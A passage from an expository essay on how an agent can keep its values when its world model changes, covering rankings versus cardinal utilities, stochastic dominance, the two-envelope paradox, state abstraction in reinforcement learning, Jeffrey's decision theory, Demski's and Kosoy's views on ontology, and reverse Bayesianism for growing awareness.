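That missing distance matters when a new outcome mixes old ones that are far apart in the ranking. For instance, an old model that recognises only the living and the dead might match a patient in a deep coma partly to each. Suppose the agent in the corridor finds a doorway that corresponds to old square 1 or old square 4, each with probability one half. If the four squares have utilities of 0, 1, 9 and 10, the doorway has an expected utility of 5 and is better than square 2, which has a utility of 1. If the utilities are 0, 9, 9.5 and 10, the doorway's expected utility is still 5, but square 2 is better because its utility is now 9. Both sets of utilities give the same ranking of the squares, so an agent that stored only the ranking cannot tell whether the doorway or square 2 is better by its own values.

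The ranking doesn't show how far square 2 is from the worst square to the best. It is a tenth of the way up under the first set of utilities and nine tenths under the second. The doorway, which gives an even chance of the best square, falls between those two positions.

Some mixtures can be compared without such a number. One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, at every level of the ranking, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level or better. *Betting on Bets* (2026) gives the equivalent condition for X to dominate Y as F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z, where F_X(z) is the chance that lottery X yields z or less. Dominance is only a partial order, because neither lottery dominates the other when F_X and F_Y cross.

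| Outcome | Chance of square 2 or better | Chance of square 3 or better | Chance of square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New middle square | About 1 | About 0.5 | 0 |
| Doorway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Apart from rounding in the fitted probabilities, the middle square does at least as well as old square 2 in every column, so it dominates. The doorway does worse than old square 2 in the first column and better in the other two, so neither dominates the other.

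To see why this is the right condition, number the outcomes from worst to best and write a lottery's expected utility as

EU(L) = u₁ + Σ (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ) · P(L yields outcome k + 1 or better).

Because the outcomes are ranked, none of the gaps in brackets is negative. A lottery with higher chances at every level therefore has the higher expected utility, however large the gaps are. If each of two lotteries has the higher chance at some level, either can have the higher expected utility, depending on the sizes of the gaps. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) applies this to a planner who assigns goods by lottery and knows only how each person ranks them. The planner can confidently compare two lotteries on a person's behalf exactly when one stochastically dominates the other. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) explains dominance similarly, in terms of all agents who prefer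 more to less and maximise expected utility.

The share of comparisons a ranking can settle depends on the number of outcomes. If someone picks two lotteries over n ranked outcomes at random, with every lottery equally likely, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/n. To prove this, subtract the second lottery's probabilities from the first's, going from the best outcome to the worst. The n differences sum to zero, and the first lottery dominates if every running total before the last is positive. Exactly one of the n rotations of such a list, made by moving entries from the front to the back, has this property. All the rotations are equally likely, so each lottery has a 1/n chance of dominating the other. A ranking therefore settles half of these comparisons with four outcomes, and one in five hundred with a thousand.

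A good translation map spreads a new outcome over old outcomes that resemble it. If similar outcomes are also close in the ranking, most comparisons will be like the one between the middle square and its neighbours. A ranking becomes unreliable when a new outcome resembles two old ones of very different value, and mistakes in those cases are often the most harmful.

Cardinal utilities have no corresponding weakness when their zero or unit changes. Because the probabilities in each translation sum to 1,

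(aU + b)∘φ = a(U∘φ) + b.

The agent can rescale before or after translating and get the same result, but changes that keep only the order can alter it. For example, taking square roots of 0, 1, 9 and 10 keeps their ranking but puts the middle square ahead of the doorway, by 1.99 to 1.58. With the original values, the doorway was ahead by 5 to 4.97.

All this assumes that the agent should treat partial correspondence as chance, which one might dispute. The middle square is a definite place, and an agent standing there has no uncertainty to resolve about whether it is really in square 2 or square 3. The 0.503 measures how well the square's behaviour matches that of an old one. Averaging is a reasonable default, but someone who cared about a property that only matched squares have, such as being exactly one step from an end, would have reason to reject it. The same objection applies to dominance,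 which also involves treating the numbers in φ as probabilities.

### Why averaging ratios can contradict itself

An agent that stores ratios knows how much outcomes differ in value, which a ranking doesn't record. If it expresses every old outcome as a multiple of one fixed reference, it can average those multiples as it would average utilities. This is risky when the value of the reference is uncertain after translation.

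Suppose a new outcome N is equally likely to be worth twice or half as much as the reference R. The average of N/R is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which suggests that N is better. But R is equally likely to be worth half or twice as much as N, so the average of R/N is also 1.25, which suggests that R is better. These conclusions can't both be right, and the ratios alone don't determine which is wrong. In each row below, N is worth twice as much as R in one case and half as much in the other.

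| Values of N and R in the first case | Values of N and R in the second case | Average of N | Average of R | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 1 | N |
| 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Neither |
| 2 and 1 | 5 and 10 | 3.5 | 5.5 | R |

The second row is the two-envelope paradox. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and a person who has picked one at random seems to gain 25% on average by switching, and then another 25% by switching back. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, agrees that the average of B/A is 1.25, where A is the amount in the first envelope and B is the amount in the second. The error is the rule that one should switch whenever this average is greater than 1. The relevant quantity is the average of B divided by the average of A, which is 1. Dividing by A makes the amount in the first envelope the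 unit of measurement, and this unit is larger when switching loses money than when it gains money.

Dividing both amounts by a common denominator, their total A + B, removes the contradiction. Each envelope then holds either one third or two thirds of the total, which averages to one half. The two shares always add up to 1, so their averages cannot both exceed one half.

They can still give the wrong answer. In the first and third rows of the table, N and R also have average shares of one half each, although one of them is better. Ackermans proves that a condition he calls ratio commensurability rules this out. It requires that, when the possibilities are divided into cases within which both ratios are constant, the denominator has the same average size in every case. Comparing the averaged ratios then gives the same result as comparing the averaged values. For the envelopes, the total A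 + B meets this condition if its average is finite, but A does not. In the first row of the table, R is the denominator that meets it.

Averaging the logarithms of the ratios also avoids the contradiction, since log 2 and log ½ cancel. But it gives a tie in all three rows, so it discards the same information.

Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* has an example closer to the question of values, a choice between sparing two elephants or one human from pain. By an old estimate, an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human. Helping the elephants is therefore twice as good as helping the human if every animal counts equally, but half as good if moral weight is proportional to neurons. With even odds on the two views, helping the elephants has 5/4 the expected value of helping the human if the human's value is held fixed, but the ratio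 is reversed if the elephants' value is held fixed.

According to Reducing Suffering, this has a solution if the doubt is purely factual. Suppose the agent has one utility function, which measures pleasure by neural activity in certain parts of the brain, and knows that a happy human scores 1. If it thinks two happy elephants are equally likely to score 0.5 or 2, their expected utility is 1.25, and the calculation in the other direction is a mistake. If the doubt is about what to value, there are two utility functions and no fact that gives them a common unit. Multiplying the one that ranks the human higher by 1,000 changes the expected utilities from 1.25 for the elephants and 1 for the human to 251 and 500.5, which reverses the ranking. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes taking human welfare as the fixed unit, on the grounds that people understand the value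 of welfare through their own experience of it, which is a reason that a table of ratios could not provide.

An agent can therefore store ratios safely if it translates every outcome into one unit before dividing, but then it is using utilities with a fixed zero. Translating each pairwise ratio separately does differ from using utilities, but it can produce ratios that contradict each other.

### When outcomes merge

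When several outcomes become one, the agent has to combine their old values. The agent that valued a visit to the morning star at 2 and a visit to the evening star at 1 needs weights to get a single value for a visit to Venus. Equal weights give 1.5. If the weights are probabilities, this weighted averaging is the rule that Richard Jeffrey's decision theory applies to propositions. A ranking only places Venus somewhere between the two old positions. If the agent valued a visit to Mars at 1.4, the ranking doesn't determine whether Mars now comes above or below Venus.

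De Blanc's second map, φ⁻¹, gives such weights for the corridor. An agent would need this map if it had believed the corridor had five squares and then learned that it had four. The map matches the second of the four squares to square 2 of the five with probability 0.715, to square 3 with probability 0.270 and to square 1 with probability 0.014.

The two maps together show a small advantage for rankings. Suppose the agent moves from four squares to five and later returns to four, each time translating the values it currently holds. Its utilities start at 0, 1, 9 and 10, become 0, 1, 4.97, 9 and 10 after the first shift, and end at 0, 2.06, 7.84 and 10. Stochastic dominance is enough to establish the squares' order at both steps, so a stored ranking is unchanged at the end. But square 2's utility has moved from a tenth of the way between the worst and best squares to about a fifth, which changes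 the gambles the agent would accept. De Blanc notes that mapping there and back nearly recovers the initial information, but these small errors could add up over many shifts. An agent can avoid the drift by keeping its original utilities and translating directly from them each time.

Merging is also a standard technique in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Treating many states as one makes a problem smaller and quicker to solve. Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an action's value is the total reward to expect after taking it, with later rewards usually discounted. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman,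 2006) classifies ways of merging states by what the merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates how these ways of merging affect a system that plans with the merged model and one that learns action values by trial and error (Q-learning).

| What merged states share | Planning with the merged model | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
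| Rewards and transitions | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The optimal value of every action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the actions it rates highest are optimal |
| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

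*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) corrects one detail of this hierarchy. States that share rewards and transitions have the same optimal values, but their values can differ under a policy that depends on a detail the merger ignores, because that policy may act differently in each state.

The guarantees for optimal values hold for any choice of weights, since averaging equal numbers doesn't change them. A simple example reproduces the failure in the last row. An agent starts in a hall with two doors. The left door gives no reward and leads to room A, and the right door gives a reward of 1 and leads to room B. Pressing a button ends the task with a reward of 10 in room A and 1 in room B, while waiting ends it with no reward in either room. The best action in both rooms is to press, so an abstraction that keeps only the best action merges them. In the merged model both doors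 lead to the same room, and the right door looks better by 1. The agent therefore goes right and collects 2 in total, when it could have collected 10 by going left.

Ranking all the actions in each room would not have helped, because pressing is better than waiting in both. In the hall, the agent needs to know how much better it is to be in room A, and that information has been lost.

Walsh and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world whose states have a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. An abstraction needed both positions and the colour to preserve the optimal value of every action. It needed only the two positions to preserve the best action and its value, and only the horizontal position to preserve the best action alone. The last abstraction used the fewest variables, but planning with it gave a suboptimal policy.

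*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that abstractions keeping only the best action give the smallest model that can still represent the optimal policy. An agent that already knows what to do in every state can therefore store its policy this way without losing anything. But an agent whose world model has changed usually has to work out a new policy, and it can't do that from its old best actions alone.

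Storing the differences in value between actions might be a good compromise. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (Cao and Zhou, 2024) studies abstractions that merge states whenever these differences are the same. They discard more than abstractions that keep optimal values and less than those that keep only the best action, and they preserve how much value each wrong choice loses. Decisions often require only these differences. In planning hospital discharges, for example, a patient's priority depends on how much another day in hospital would change the risk of readmission, not on the overall level of risk. In a simulation where 120 variables affected the outcome equally under either action and only three affected which action was better, estimating the differences directly gave better policies from small samples than estimating each action's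 full value.

But Cao and Zhou also prove that planning on states merged this way is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy. In the two-room example, if waiting earns 9 in room A and still nothing in room B, pressing is better than waiting by exactly 1 in both rooms. The abstraction therefore merges the rooms, and the agent again takes the right-hand door. Comparing only the actions available in each state leaves out differences between states. Cardinal utilities over outcomes include both kinds of difference because they compare every outcome with every other.

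An abstraction that works in one model may fail in another. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a policy that is optimal for an abstract version of one problem is inferior in a second problem, although the abstraction grouped only states with equivalent outcomes. Where the best policy does transfer, the abstract values still have no straightforward translation.

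The outcomes an agent merges in practice will seldom have exactly equal values. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) shows that merging states that are only nearly alike can give nearly optimal behaviour. The loss is bounded by a polynomial in the difference allowed between merged states. To apply a bound like this to values, the agent must know which values are close together, which a ranking doesn't record.

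## Valuing propositions instead of complete worlds

Splitting and merging cause trouble partly because an agent assigns values to complete outcomes, which are supposed to settle everything it cares about, and a better world model may show that they don't. Decision theorists encountered this problem in the 1950s, and one response was a theory in which the agent never has to value a complete outcome.

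### Savage's small worlds

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory of choice under uncertainty that is still a standard one. It describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. Each state specifies everything outside the agent's control, each consequence has a utility, and each act assigns a consequence to every state. If an agent's ranking of acts meets Savage's conditions, the ranking determines a probability for each state and a cardinal utility for each consequence.

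Nobody can list complete histories of the world, which Savage called the grand world. People therefore apply the theory to small worlds, which are models that leave out most details. But people can reach different probabilities or preferences for the same decision depending on how coarsely they frame it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of lemonade, which is better on hot days than on cold ones. Suppose a glass is worth 3 in hot weather and 1 in cold weather, each extra glass adds as much value as the first, and the agent thinks hot and cold weather are equally likely. A ticket for a glass only if the weather is hot is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and one for a glass only if the weather is cold is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

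Now suppose an analyst frames the decision coarsely, with "a glass of lemonade" as a single consequence. The first ticket is worth three times as much to the agent as the second, and the prize seems to be the same, so the analyst concludes that the agent thinks hot weather is three times as likely as cold. That gives hot weather a probability of 0.75, instead of the 0.5 it has in the fine framing. As long as lemonade is the only prize, all the agent's bets fit the wrong probability. If the analyst instead uses the right probability and gives lemonade its average utility of 2, both tickets are worth 1, and the model no longer represents the agent's preference for the first.

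Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, concludes that Savage's formula is sure to give correct results only when the outcomes specify everything the agent cares about. But more detailed outcomes create another problem, because Savage's theory counts every possible assignment of outcomes to states as an act and requires the agent to rank them all. If "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the agent must rank an act that provides lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later defence of Jeffrey's alternative, gives the example of an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains.

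Savage's example of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that a swimmer might get cramp and drown. How good the swim is therefore depends on how likely these events are, and the same is true of almost anything else one might call an outcome. Shafer (1986) concludes in *Savage Revisited* that people construct small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis inside one is an argument by analogy with a game of chance, though the argument may or may not be a good one.

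### Averaging over the parts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the distinction between states, acts and consequences in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory an agent has beliefs and preferences about the same things, namely propositions such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability U. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is

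U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the swim has a 25% chance of being in warm water, which is worth 8, and a 75% chance of being in cold water, which is worth 4. The swim is then worth 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. If the agent later divides the cold swims into two equally likely kinds, calm ones worth 6 and rough ones worth 2, the swim is worth 0.25 × 8 + 0.375 × 6 + 0.375 × 2, which is still 5.

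A partition divides a proposition into parts, exactly one of which must be true if the proposition is. Joyce calls Jeffrey's rule partition invariant because every partition gives the same answer. The answers agree because the product P · U adds up across parts, as mass does. Desirability is like density, the total mass divided by the total volume, and cutting an object into smaller pieces doesn't change its overall density. The agent can therefore use a coarse description of a decision without first working out the finest one.

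Ethan Bolker, a mathematician, proved in the 1960s that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. They must also satisfy two further axioms:

- Averaging: if A is better than B and they can't both be true, "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is exactly as good as either.
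- Impartiality: suppose A and B are equally good, and a third proposition C is better or worse than both. If no two of the three can be true together, and "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable. The axiom requires this test to give the same answer whichever C the agent uses.

Averaging is weaker than the independence condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and it doesn't directly rule out the preferences that Allais found. Impartiality is harder to justify without assuming the theory it is supposed to support. Jeffrey acknowledged this, writing that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome thinks one of Savage's axioms has the same problem.

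Bolker's theorem also assumes that the agent can divide every proposition into more specific ones, for instance by adding how a coin would land. This excludes complete worlds from the things the agent values, since a complete world has no further details to add.

Partition invariance constrains the values an agent gives to the parts but doesn't determine them. Suppose an agent values "a litre of gas" at 5, then distinguishes nitrogen, oxygen and chlorine and considers them equally likely. Values of 5, 5 and 5 satisfy partition invariance, but so do 30, 30 and −45, and the agent could also decide that the original 5 was a mistake.

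### What the preferences leave open

Preferences between propositions determine less than preferences between lotteries do. Bolker proved that a second pair of desirabilities and probabilities represents the same preferences exactly when

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d) and P′ = P · (cU + d).

Here ad − bc must be positive, cU + d must be positive for every proposition, and the new probabilities must still sum to 1. The change from U to U′ is called a fractional linear transformation. If c is zero, the transformation is positive affine, and the probabilities stay the same.

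The table shows an example with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, where exactly one of A and B must be true.

| Proposition | Original probability | Original desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| A or B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both versions rank A first, the whole second and B last. The product P · U is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B in each version, so the changes in probability and desirability offset each other. The lemonade tickets showed the same trade-off, since a better prize at a probability of 0.5 looked just like an ordinary prize at 0.75. If nothing is better than A or worse than B, c can take any value between −1 and 1, and A's probability any value between 0 and 1.

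The sizes of differences are not fixed either. In the original version, A is as far above the whole as B is below it, but in the new version B is three times as far away. Preferences do fix a ratio of two ratios of differences. Add a proposition C with a desirability of 0.5, which becomes 0.4 in the new version. Then

[(A − whole) / (C − whole)] / [(A − B) / (C − B)] = 1.5

in both versions, with each letter standing for a desirability. For n propositions, this leaves n − 3 independent numbers about desirability, one fewer than cardinal utility records.

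The missing number can matter after an ontology shift. Suppose de Blanc's method matches a new outcome to A or B with probability one half each. With the original desirabilities, the new outcome is worth 0, which is as good as the whole. With the new desirabilities, it is worth 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2/3, which is worse than the whole. An agent that stored only its preferences between propositions couldn't tell which value is right.

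This is easy to fix if the agent also stores its probabilities, which an agent with a probabilistic world model already has. Requiring P′ to equal P makes c zero, so only the zero and unit of desirability remain arbitrary, as with cardinal utility. The difficulty is more serious for economists who want to infer people's beliefs from their choices alone. Joyce replies that beliefs don't depend on preferences in that way, since a Buddhist who had extinguished every desire could still consider some events unlikely. He also argues that rival theories yield unique probabilities only under implausible assumptions about how many prospects an agent can rank.

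An agent that stores ratios should fix its zero to something other than its current expectations, because those change when it learns something. Jeffrey's theory allows the desirability of the whole to serve as the zero, so that each proposition is measured by how much better or worse it is than what the agent already expects. Suppose new evidence raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.75 while A and B stay at 1 and −1. The whole then rises from 0 to 0.5. Measured from the new zero, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth −1.5, so B has gone from being as bad as A is good to being three times as bad. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that an agent cannot in general keep both its basic values and a zero for the whole when it updates its beliefs, and takes this as support for treating the zero as a convention.

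Critics of Jeffrey's theory also object that it confuses evidence with causes. In Broome's example, twins who think alike each choose whether to be nice or nasty. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each twin expects the other to make the same choice with probability 0.9. The desirability of being nice is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and that of being nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Jeffrey's theory therefore favors being nice, even though each twin gets more by being nasty whatever the other does, and neither twin's choice influences the other's.

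Broome answers that the theory is sound as an account of how good things are, even if it is wrong about what to do. A twin would be glad to learn that they were going to be nice. Joyce likewise argues that causal decision theory, on which the twins should be nasty, needs Jeffrey's account of desirability as its foundation. An agent could therefore store its values in Jeffrey's form and still choose its actions by their causal effects.

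### Demski's case against utility functions over worlds

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) applies Jeffrey's theory to the problem of ontology. Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and its utility function assigns each configuration a number that a computer could calculate to any desired precision. If the universe is made of quarks and the agent values beauty, its utility function must include a way to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks.

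Demski starts from what the agent can think about. This gives tables and quarks equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. The agent can value a proposition about a table without knowing what tables are made of. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function over worlds, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

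For de Blanc's temperature agent, this means that "the region is on target" can remain a proposition after the move to quantum physics. The agent adds propositions about quantum states instead of replacing its old ones. By Jeffrey's rule, the desirability of a quantum proposition Q is

U(Q) = Σ P(s | Q) · U(s and Q), summing over the old descriptions s.

This is de Blanc's formula if P(s | Q) takes the place of the translation map φ and U(s and Q) equals U(s). The second condition means that the quantum details don't matter to the agent once it knows the temperature. Jeffrey's theory turns the translation map into ordinary beliefs, which the agent can correct as it gathers evidence. It also lets the agent care about new details, which de Blanc's formula doesn't.

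The agent still has to find values for the combinations. In Armstrong's example of the smiling face labelled "sad", the old values cover only faces whose captions match. The averaging rule barely restricts the value of a mismatched image, because such images are extremely improbable and contribute almost nothing to the average. The agent could value one at 1 or at 0 and remain coherent.

Demski's other argument concerns values that no computer could calculate from a complete world. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day it likes and −10 if it never presses it. A program that searches an endless history for a press will never finish if there isn't one. But the agent can estimate the probability that it will eventually press the button, and lower that estimate each day it doesn't. Demski later explained that this argument was separate from his points about defining beliefs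 and values on events, and that he had combined all three to sharpen the contrast.

### Kosoy's reply

In a review of Demski's essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that ontology is a real problem but thinks Jeffrey's theory is only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions and how observations change their desirability. It would also need theorems showing that the resulting agent behaves well. Demski hopes to get these from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, but Kosoy thinks he has not shown that it can provide them.

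Kosoy also doubts the argument about the button. Suppose the agent picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. The probability that it ever presses the button is then a version of Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Valuing propositions instead of worlds therefore makes the calculation possible only for some beliefs.

Her second criticism is that an agent can handle changes of ontology without giving up its utility function. As evidence, she cites Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which attaches value to the computations that the universe runs instead of to physical states. Each hypothesis combines its own set of physical states with beliefs about how those states relate to the outputs of programs. A procedure called the bridge transform then infers which programs the universe is running, roughly by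 checking whether their outputs make a difference to the physical state. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if a program's output were 0, and with probability 0.2 if it were 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3, so the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.3. The agent's loss function, a utility function with the sign reversed, applies to facts about computations, which have the same form in every hypothesis. An agent that wants diamonds would have a theory of physics in which "diamond" is well defined, and would count a history containing diamonds as real if the universe runs the computations that simulate that history.

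An infra-Bayesian agent represents its beliefs as sets of probability distributions rather than single distributions. Kosoy says the method needs this because, with ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

Kosoy and Appel considered a simpler approach, which maps each hypothesis's physical states to the ontology in which the agent's values are defined. They rejected it partly because it makes some absurd hypotheses too easy to state. Once a hypothesis includes a map to paperclips, for example, it takes little extra complexity to add that a constant of physics doubles when all the paperclips are red. The same worry applies to de Blanc's translation maps if an agent has to consider many hypotheses, each with its own map.

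The drawback of the proposal is that it requires a condition called monotonicity, which roughly means that running more computations can never make the universe worse. If an agent cares only about its experiences of a red room and a green room, having both must be at least as good as having only one, and having neither must be the worst case. No world can therefore be worse than the destruction of the universe. Many people disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that would be worse than none.

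The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, because a closer look at the world might reveal computations the agent had missed. This leads to monotonicity, but it also lets an agent move to a more detailed ontology without contradicting its earlier conclusions. Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, including that people are not perfect physicalists, that the formalism contains a mistake, and that one should accept the strange conclusions. In a review about a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection.

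*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the condition with a revised bridge transform, which assumes that the universe runs no more computations than the agent's beliefs imply. An agent can now consider some worlds worse than nothing. But the revised transform can lead to overconfident conclusions. If the agent's model has only one physical state and the agent knows nothing about a program's output, the transform implies that physics and the program are unconnected. A finer model could show that the physical state records the output. The agent would then have to reverse a conclusion that the original transform would have left open, and this could happen in the kind of world-model change the theory was meant to handle. The theory also lacks results about how well such an agent can learn.

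*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that Jeffrey's approach suits agents that are part of the world they reason about. According to the essay, such an agent must be able to assign probabilities to its own actions and shouldn't have to rank events it considers impossible. Jeffrey's theory meets both requirements and Savage's meets neither. This strengthens the case for propositions, but it doesn't answer Kosoy's question about where new propositions come from, and the essay grants that the theory leaves other problems for such agents unsolved.

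### Whether comparisons or propositions do the work

Jeffrey's theory and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem both start from comparisons and can recover the same information from them. Suppose the temperature agent gives "on target" a probability of 0.3 and "far too hot" a probability of 0.2, and considers "slightly warm" exactly as good as "on target or far too hot". If one of those two is true, the probability that it is "on target" is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. "Slightly warm" is therefore 60% of the way from "far too hot" to "on target", the same figure found from the agent's choices between lotteries.

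The benefits of Jeffrey's theory depend on what the agent attaches value to, whichever format it stores those values in. If it stores a numerical desirability for "the region is on target", it can keep that number when it adopts quantum physics. If it stores only a ranking of complete arrangements of atoms, it faces de Blanc's crisis just as it would if it stored utilities for them. Kosoy and Appel's proposal supports this, since it keeps a numerical loss function and changes only what the numbers are attached to. Storing comparisons without probabilities is a disadvantage, because the agent then can't value a new outcome that corresponds to A with some probability and to B otherwise.

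Choosing the right propositions still doesn't settle what they mean in a new ontology, as with the carbon-13 diamond. Kosoy and Appel treat the meaning of "diamond" as a matter of definition, and definitions that apply to the same objects in our universe may apply to different objects in others.

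## When new outcomes appear

A translation map works only when each new outcome resembles some old one, but some new outcomes resemble none. Economists call the discovery of such an outcome "growing awareness," and they have a theory of which beliefs and values an agent keeps when this happens.

### A theory of growing awareness

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, distinguish three kinds of discovery.

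- New consequences: before the voyages to the New World, Europeans knew that sex could spread disease, but they had never encountered syphilis.
- New acts: the invention of options trading gave investors new ways to make and lose money, although gains and losses were already familiar.
- New links between acts and consequences: French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the disease but didn't suspect that one led to the other.

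In the theory, a state assigns a consequence to every act. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, the four old states and five new ones. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two. Discovering a new link between an act and a consequence adds no states, but the agent must give a positive probability to some that it had considered impossible.

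The agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery. For new consequences, two axioms connect its old preferences with its new ones:

- Invariant risk preferences: the agent ranks lotteries over the old consequences in the same order as before.
- Awareness consistency: if two acts have the same results as each other in every new state, the agent ranks them as it did when it knew only the old states.

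Karni and Vierø prove that the new utility function then matches the old one on all the old consequences, up to a positive affine transformation. The probabilities of the old states shrink in proportion, so for any two old states s and t,

P(s) / P(t) = P′(s) / P′(t),

where P and P′ are the probabilities before and after the discovery. Suppose two states had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent now gives the new states 0.25 in total. The old probabilities fall to 0.45 and 0.3, and the first state is still 1.5 times as probable as the second. The theory's name comes from the fact that ordinary Bayesian updating does the opposite. If the agent later ruled out the new states, the old probabilities would return to 0.6 and 0.4.

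The ratios in this result are ratios of probabilities, so the result doesn't support storing values as ratios. For values, the theory preserves the ranking of lotteries, and therefore cardinal utility.

The theory also assumes that values are stable rather than deriving their stability. Dropping the first axiom wouldn't change this, because awareness consistency already implies that axiom. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) note that other economists have proved this, in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a sequel with the same main title as the original. Roughly, suppose one act yields lottery p in every old state, another yields lottery q in every old state, and the two acts have the same result as each other in every new state. Awareness consistency requires the agent to rank these acts as it ranked p and q before the discovery. Since the acts differ only in whether they yield p or q, the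 agent must still rank p and q as it did before.

Neither axiom gives a reason why tastes should stay the same after a discovery. Someone who used to prefer instant coffee to tea may prefer tea after tasting fresh coffee for the first time. One could reply that "instant coffee, knowing there is better" is a new outcome. But if every old outcome changes in this way, there are no old outcomes left for the axioms to apply to.

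Karni and Vierø let a new consequence change the ranking of acts. Karni and colleagues give the example of an injured athlete who is sure of competing next year without treatment, but thinks a painkiller would give an even chance of competing next month instead. Then the athlete learns that the drug is addictive, and that anyone who takes it will compete next year at best and possibly never again. The athlete still prefers next month to next year and next year to never, but no longer wants the drug. An agent that stored only its old ranking of acts would still choose the drug.

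The athlete's discovery also rules out the old state in which the drug leads to competing next month. The 2020 version of the theory allows for this and preserves probability ratios only among the old states that remain possible.

The theory doesn't determine how probable the new states are. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows how to calculate their probabilities when the results of different acts are statistically independent. Suppose two states have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent learns that one act has a 20% chance of a result it had thought impossible. The probabilities of the old states fall to 0.56 and 0.24, and the matching new states get 0.14 and 0.06. Independence is a reasonable assumption for whether fracking contaminates groundwater and whether imported gas explodes, but not for whether someone catches HIV from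 a needle and whether they catch it from sex, because both of those depend on how common the virus is.

### Discoveries that change the old ratios

Even the ratios of old probabilities should sometimes change. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house after the partner had claimed to be working late. The person concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party, which the person had never considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, though the person was already aware of both possibilities.

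In another of their examples, an outcome splits. A filmgoer knows that tonight's film is in French or German and is either a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and the filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose the filmgoer had thought thrillers and comedies equally likely, but now thinks that there is an 80% chance of easy language and that thrillers make up 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones. The probability of a thriller then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

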